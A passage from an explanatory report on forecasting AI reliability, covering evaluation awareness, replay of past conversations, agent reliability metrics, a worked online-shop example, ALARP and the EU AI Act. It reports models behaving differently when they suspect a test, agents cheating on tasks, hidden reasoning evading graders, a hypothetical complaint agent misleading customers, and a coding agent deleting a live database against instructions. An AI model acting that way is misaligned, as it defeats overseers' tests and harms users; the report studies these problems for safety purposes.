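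These measures mean very different things. The copy asked directly often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, and recognising an exam question does not make a model behave deceptively. The 26.8% figure comes almost entirely from one scheming test, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples and had a rate of 44%. In most of the other scheming tests, the rate was 4% or less. Developers therefore have to measure awareness separately for each test.

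Models suspect a test at similar rates in replay and in real use, which is the method's strongest advantage over invented tests. If they also do so in the same sort of conversation, their suspicions affect the forecast and the real rate of misbehaviour alike. Similar averages cannot guarantee this for rare, dangerous situations. For example, an agent that finds an unprotected password may suspect a trap, whether or not there is one.

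Newer models recognise tests more often. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) relays OpenAI's acknowledgement in December 2026 that a model which notices a test may give the answers its evaluators expect. Besides using fixed tests, the company monitors models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that search for misbehaviour. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor.

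Anthropic checks a model's internals as well as its words for awareness of being tested. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigating model used interpretability tools to examine transcripts of an automated audit, and a judge scored each one. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system card reports that in 43% of transcripts, this awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post objects that the card does not report whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader cannot correct the audit's results for the effect of awareness.

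A fall in stated awareness may not be good news either. Forkast, a news site, reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found that 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol contained statements about being in an alignment test, down from 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have suspected tests less often, or it may have mentioned its suspicions less often.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

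The most direct way to find out whether a model behaves better because it recognises a test is to change what it believes about its situation. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes such an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features related to being tested, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Its good behaviour in the original tests had therefore depended partly on recognising them.

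Other researchers have told models that they are in a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task designed to tempt models to cheat and added a line identifying it as part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The post describes its findings as very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. On an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 still cheated.

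By contrast, the OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that models behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real situations. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six showed this gap. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose shifted its results substantially in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test.

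These results may be compatible. The line added to Fable's task mentioned a test and implied that the test measured behaviour. A model that thinks a test is about finishing the job might ignore a warning, while one that thinks it is about obeying warnings might stop. If so, how often a model suspects a test is a poor guide to how misleading the results are. A developer needs to know what the model thinks the test rewards, and to compare its behaviour with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, which is possible only after some real use. Because the error can go in either direction, the developer also cannot rely on assuming that the true rate is somewhat higher than the measured one.

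### What replay cannot cover

Rare failures remain difficult to forecast. OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, a failure at that rate could occur 500 times daily. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations is about poisons, and a failure occurs in 1 in 10,000 of those and nowhere else. Replaying 100,000 conversations about poisons would produce about ten failures, and dividing that failure rate by 1,000 gives the overall rate of one in ten million. The method works only if the developer knows which conversations to sample more heavily. It would miss a failure with an unexpected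 trigger, such as a question about a fishing trip.

Replay also depends on how people used the previous model. If the new one can control a computer or manage a bank account, people will ask for things that no old conversation contains. The forecasts so far cover successive versions of GPT-5, which people used in similar ways, so they do not show how well replay would work after a larger change in abilities.

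The published ChatGPT forecasts also simulate only one reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve them, but this is less reassuring for agents that work for hours. If an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful action at each step, about 1% of its 1,000-step runs will include one. That chance also changes during a run, because the agent may meet an obstacle and look for a way around it. Every step can also seem acceptable when the result is not. OpenAI paused internal use of one long-running model after incidents of misbehaviour and built new tests from them. It found that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in use, and it recommends that tests match the length of real runs. Tests built this way can prevent a failure from recurring, but only after it has happened at least once.

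The graders also limit the forecast, because they detect many kinds of deception by reading the model's reasoning. This works only while the reasoning reveals the model's intent. If a future model left out the important steps, the graders would miss deceptive replies both in the replay and after release. The forecast would then match the measured rate even though both were too low.

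## How the conditions combine in a decision to deploy

A developer with a forecast of how often a system will misbehave still has to decide whether to release it, for which tasks, and with how much supervision. The decision depends on several conditions, and a system can do well on one and badly on another. For example, an agent may give the same result on every run and still state high confidence when it is wrong.

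### Several measurements on the same agents

Most researchers have studied one condition at a time, each with different models. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured several conditions on the same 15 models, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which require a general assistant to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, leaving out the rest because other researchers had found errors in them. In these tasks, the agent talks to customers, changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated airline.

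For each agent, the researchers:

- ran every task five times under the same conditions, with the temperature at 0 where the provider allowed it;
- reworded every task in five ways without changing its meaning;
- made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, for example by timing out;
- changed data formats and the names of tool settings, so that "14:00:00" might become "2:00 PM";
- asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100;
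- had another language model search the records for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

They measured robustness as a ratio. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when the instructions change scores 72/80 = 0.9. For consistency, they used this formula and averaged it over all tasks:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs of a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. If four succeed, p is 0.8 and the score is 0.36; if three succeed, the score is 0.04. According to Princeton University's results page, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an earlier formula mistakenly gave 0 to every task with mixed results until four readers pointed out the error. The corrected score is still somewhat too high for erratic agents. An agent with a 50% chance of success should score 0, but over five runs it will average 0.2 because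 five runs can't split evenly.

An agent that always fails has an outcome consistency of 1, so high consistency alone isn't enough reason to deploy an agent. The least accurate agent in the tracker succeeds 16.7% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while another succeeds 50.3% of the time and scores 0.55.

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

The researchers' overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, which here means only how well an agent's confidence matches its results (1 minus the Brier score). Over two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

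These ranges exaggerate the contrast, because every agent already scores between 0.84 and 0.99 on robustness and has little room to improve. The consistency scores, which range from 0.69 to 0.84, are better evidence. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run, but in a different order. Most coped well when tools failed, but the effect of rewording an instruction varied widely between models.

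Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Part of the gain in calibration may come simply from higher success rates. An agent that states 90% confidence after every task has a calibration error of 60 percentage points if it succeeds 30% of the time and 10 points if it succeeds 80% of the time, but its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases. The most accurate agent in the tracker has an AUROC of 0.54, so its confidence is of little help in deciding which results a person should check.

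Flawed tests also distorted the measurements. When the team removed the 24 faulty tasks from τ-bench, calibration improved for almost every agent. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is rightly confident in its solution looks overconfident. On GAIA, agents could find the answers in a file stored with the task or on websites that held copies of the benchmark. The team closed these loopholes before the final experiments.

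The results come from two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and they could differ with another scaffold. With only 26 airline tasks, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of up to 8 percentage points. A language model judged the rule violations and may have made mistakes. A temperature of 0 may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The agents stated their confidence after finishing each task, so those ratings don't help an operator decide whether to let them start.

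### Whether enough capability would settle the matter

One reason to measure reliability separately from accuracy is that two equally accurate agents can differ in whether anyone can foresee which tasks they will fail. One objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can truthfully state 100% confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect agents but consider today's agents too far from perfection for it to matter.

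In *New Paper*, a blog post about the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped being a concern. They expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the one before. Progress would then be much slower than a straight line through their data, which would reach perfect reliability in three years.

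Recent agents are still far from that level on everyday work. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports results from ShellBench, a benchmark of 100 tasks involving emails, calendars, spreadsheets and receipts. Even agents built on the leading models left four in ten tasks incomplete on average.

Much easier tasks test the objection more fairly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and given several tries they could solve at least one question in every group. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a group four times.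 The average for the five best models was 85.8%.

The models clearly have the ability but lack consistency. Their failures are not entirely random, though. If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right in only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of groups. The actual figure is higher because mistakes cluster in certain groups. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from questions about images, so an operator could avoid many failures by not giving the model such questions.

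These rates don't apply to easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, so the best models do well by human standards. Whether a 3% failure rate is acceptable depends on the consequences of a failure.

### One agent before and after a change

Suppose an online shop has an agent that receives 10,000 customer requests a month. It acts on the 8,000 it is most confident about and leaves the other 2,000 to staff. It handles 97% of the 8,000 correctly, so it makes 240 errors. It would have handled 60% of the other 2,000 correctly, so its accuracy on all requests would be 89.6%. If its confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, the 8,000 would be a random selection and it would make about 832 errors.

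The shop then changes its returns policy. Accuracy on the requests the agent acts on falls to 85%, but its confidence stays the same. It therefore acts on just as many requests and makes 1,200 errors. A manager who monitored only the agent's confidence would see nothing unusual.

Suppose each correct action saves $5 of staff time and each error costs $50. The agent is worth using when its accuracy exceeds 50/55, or about 91%. It meets that threshold before the change but not afterwards. The table compares some of the shop's options over a month.

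| Situation | Actions | Errors | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 8,000 | 240 | +$26,800 |
| Before the change, with uninformative confidence | 8,000 | 832 | −$5,760 |
| After the change, if nobody notices | 8,000 | 1,200 | −$26,000 |
| After the change, if staff stop the agent after 800 actions | 800 | 120 | −$2,600 |
| After the change, if the shop excludes the affected requests | 6,000 | 180 | +$20,100 |

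To stop the agent in time, staff could check 50 random actions from every 800 and switch it off if they find five or more errors. Because the change is so large, this rule has an 89% chance of catching it in the first batch, with false alarms in about 2% of normal batches.

The last row assumes that the new policy affects only exchanges, which make up 2,000 of the 8,000 actions. Accuracy falls to 49% on exchanges and stays at 97% on everything else. The shop keeps most of the benefit by removing exchanges from the agent's operating range.

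*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) distinguishes risk, where the probabilities of outcomes are known, from epistemic uncertainty, where they are unknown or only partly known. It defines safety as the reduction of both for outcomes bad enough to count as harm. Before the policy change, the shop faces risk. It can't predict which requests will go wrong, but it can expect 240 errors, give or take about 15, and set money aside for them. After the change, its forecast fails because it did not know how the agent would behave under the new policy.

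### What is necessary and what can be replaced

Predictability doesn't strictly require a larger model, better data, better confidence estimates or more robustness, though developers often use these to make a system dependable. Suppose the shop replaces the agent with a small classifier that accepts or refuses a return based on the number of days since purchase, from 1 to 60, and whether the package is open. It has only 120 possible inputs, so staff can try them all and find any wrong decisions it learned from poor data, without needing a confidence estimate. If the returns policy changes, many of the classifier's decisions will be wrong, but staff can compare all 120 with the new policy in an afternoon.

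Nobody can try every input to a general-purpose agent, so its operator needs some other basis for a forecast. Each condition has partial substitutes.

| Condition | Possible substitute | Where the substitute fails |
|---|---|---|
| Regular improvement with scale | Tests of the finished model | Deciding whether to train the model at all |
| Good training data | A record of correctly labelled results | Situations missing from the record |
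| Informative confidence | An outside predictor, or limits on the kinds of task | Differences between runs of the same task |
| Robustness | A restricted operating range and regular checks | Unnoticed changes and irreversible mistakes |

Scale is a poor substitute for the other conditions, since larger models were not more consistent. Good training data can't make up for a faulty test, as the τ-bench answer keys showed. Confidence that was reliable in familiar circumstances did not protect the shop when those circumstances changed.

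A system's confidence is least trustworthy where training examples are rare. Varshney and Alemzadeh explain why for a classifier, which divides possible inputs into regions and is usually least confident near the boundary between them. This is sensible where it had many training examples, because the boundary runs through the cases that are hard to tell apart. But where it had none, the boundary's position depends on assumptions built into the method, so the classifier may be confident about an input only because the boundary happens to be far away. Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore recommend sending rare combinations of features to a person, however confident the system is.

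Adding a second agent to review the first may not substitute for the four conditions, because both agents may fail on the same cases. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If the reviewer missed 3% of errors independently, only about 7 of the shop's 240 errors would remain. In the worst case, the reviewer would approve all 240.

Pan and colleagues also say that any claim of reliability must include a definition of failure, the conditions in which the claim holds and evidence from those conditions. These requirements are harder to replace than the conditions in the table. After the policy change, the shop still had a definition of failure and a large record of results, but the record came from conditions that no longer existed.

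### An agent that reliably does the wrong thing

A system can meet all four conditions and still be dangerous. Suppose the shop trains a large agent on accurate records and rewards it for closing complaints. The agent closes the same complaints on every run, however customers word them, and its stated confidence is well calibrated. But it has learned to close complaints by persuading customers with valid claims to give up. If 10% of its 8,000 cases a month involve valid claims, 800 customers lose money each month while the agent still scores well on every measurement. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with what users want, and they leave such goals out of their metrics.

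Anyone who knows what the agent has learned to do can easily predict its behaviour. The shop fails to foresee the harm because it chose the wrong validity indicator, whether the complaint closed. If the shop also checked whether customers with valid claims received their money, a few dozen cases would probably reveal the problem, since the agent does the same thing every time, provided it doesn't recognise the check and behave differently. Until someone runs such a check, this consistency makes the wrong goal more harmful.

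The four conditions are not sufficient, even together. The operator also needs tests in which the intended goal and a plausible wrong one would lead to different behaviour, and an indicator that covers the harm. A broader definition of failure helps too. Pan and colleagues would count unauthorised actions and broken policies as failures even when the final result is correct. They would count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks support for an answer and asks a person.

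### Declining, restricting and limiting the damage

An operator can act on a forecast by letting the system decline some cases, by excluding whole kinds of task or by limiting what the system can do. Declining works only if someone has time to take over. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that a system acting within milliseconds needs an automatic way to stop, like a dead man's switch, which stops a train if the driver lets go.

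Limiting what a system can do requires the least prediction. If the shop's agent has no permission to issue refunds above $100, it can't issue a $10,000 refund by mistake, however misplaced its confidence. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior employee's, restricting its access like an untrusted account's, and adding checks it cannot override. Such restrictions also protect against failures nobody has thought of, though they make the agent less useful.

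Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real use, and demand more of agents that act alone. An agent that unpredictably fails one task in ten may be a useful assistant if someone checks its work, but it would be unacceptable as an unsupervised service. People often miss plausible errors on hard questions, so human review justifies a lower standard only where the reviewer can recognise a mistake.

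Companies already appear to follow this approach. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) describes a study of agents in commercial use, most of which took only a few steps before a person intervened. The teams running them named reliability as their biggest obstacle.

Rabanser and colleagues leave rule violations out of their overall score, because an average would hide the catastrophes of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time. They treat safety as a separate requirement, as aviation does with its target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nobody could confirm that rate by testing alone, since it would take about three billion hours without a failure. Aircraft engineers can also analyse how each part might fail, which is much harder to do with a neural network's weights.

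The researchers argue that their metrics could have revealed the weaknesses behind several well-known incidents, such as when Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions not to. This is plausible but untested, because they chose the incidents after they had happened and did not measure those agents beforehand.

### As low as reasonably practicable

In their advice to security agencies, Taddeo and colleagues propose adapting a rule from British safety law that requires an organisation to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The organisation may leave out a safeguard only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit comparison.

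The shop's monitoring plan illustrates the difference, if we treat its losses as a stand-in for harm to people. Checking 50 of every 800 actions means 500 checks a month, which cost $2,000 at $4 each. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month of a change like the new returns policy. If one happened, the checks would reduce the loss from about $26,000 to $2,600, so on average they save 5% of $23,400, or $1,170 a month. The checks would fail an ordinary comparison of costs and savings, but under ALARP the shop would probably have to carry them out, because $2,000 is not grossly disproportionate to $1,170.

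The calculation depends on the 5%, and an operator of an unpredictable system lacks that kind of number. Taddeo and colleagues accept that an ALARP framework would not be enough to identify and reduce these risks. They also recommend standards and certification for predictability, and audits of the whole team of people and machines instead of the AI system alone. They argue that the more serious a decision's consequences are, the lower the acceptable risk should be. If an error cost the shop $500 instead of $50, the agent would need to be 99% accurate to be worth using, so 97% would be too low even before the policy change.

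Taddeo later told a UK parliamentary committee, in evidence on autonomous weapons, that predictability problems are intrinsic to the technology and cannot feasibly be overcome. This is right if it means that no method can rule out every surprise. But it would be too pessimistic to conclude that prediction cannot improve, since outside predictors and simulated releases have anticipated some failures that simpler methods missed.

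ALARP also leaves open who decides how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of technological risk. Starr held that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people.

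Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as the standard for safety-critical systems, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. The shop's agent, for example, might make fewer errors a year than a clerk and still do more damage if most of its errors come in the weeks after a policy change. Their criticism mainly concerns military uses, where the people at risk have no say in the decision. A shop that risks only its own money can reasonably set its own limit.

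### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Providers must design these systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for instance by having backups or failing safely. People who oversee a system must be able to disregard its output or stop it.

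These duties have not yet taken effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act sets no minimum accuracy and does not require a predictability score. The closest it comes is requiring providers to state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which known or foreseeable circumstances could change that. For an agent like the shop's, a provider might state an accuracy of 97% and warn that it could fall after a policy change. An operator would know from the warning when to check the agent more closely, but not that errors would rise fivefold.
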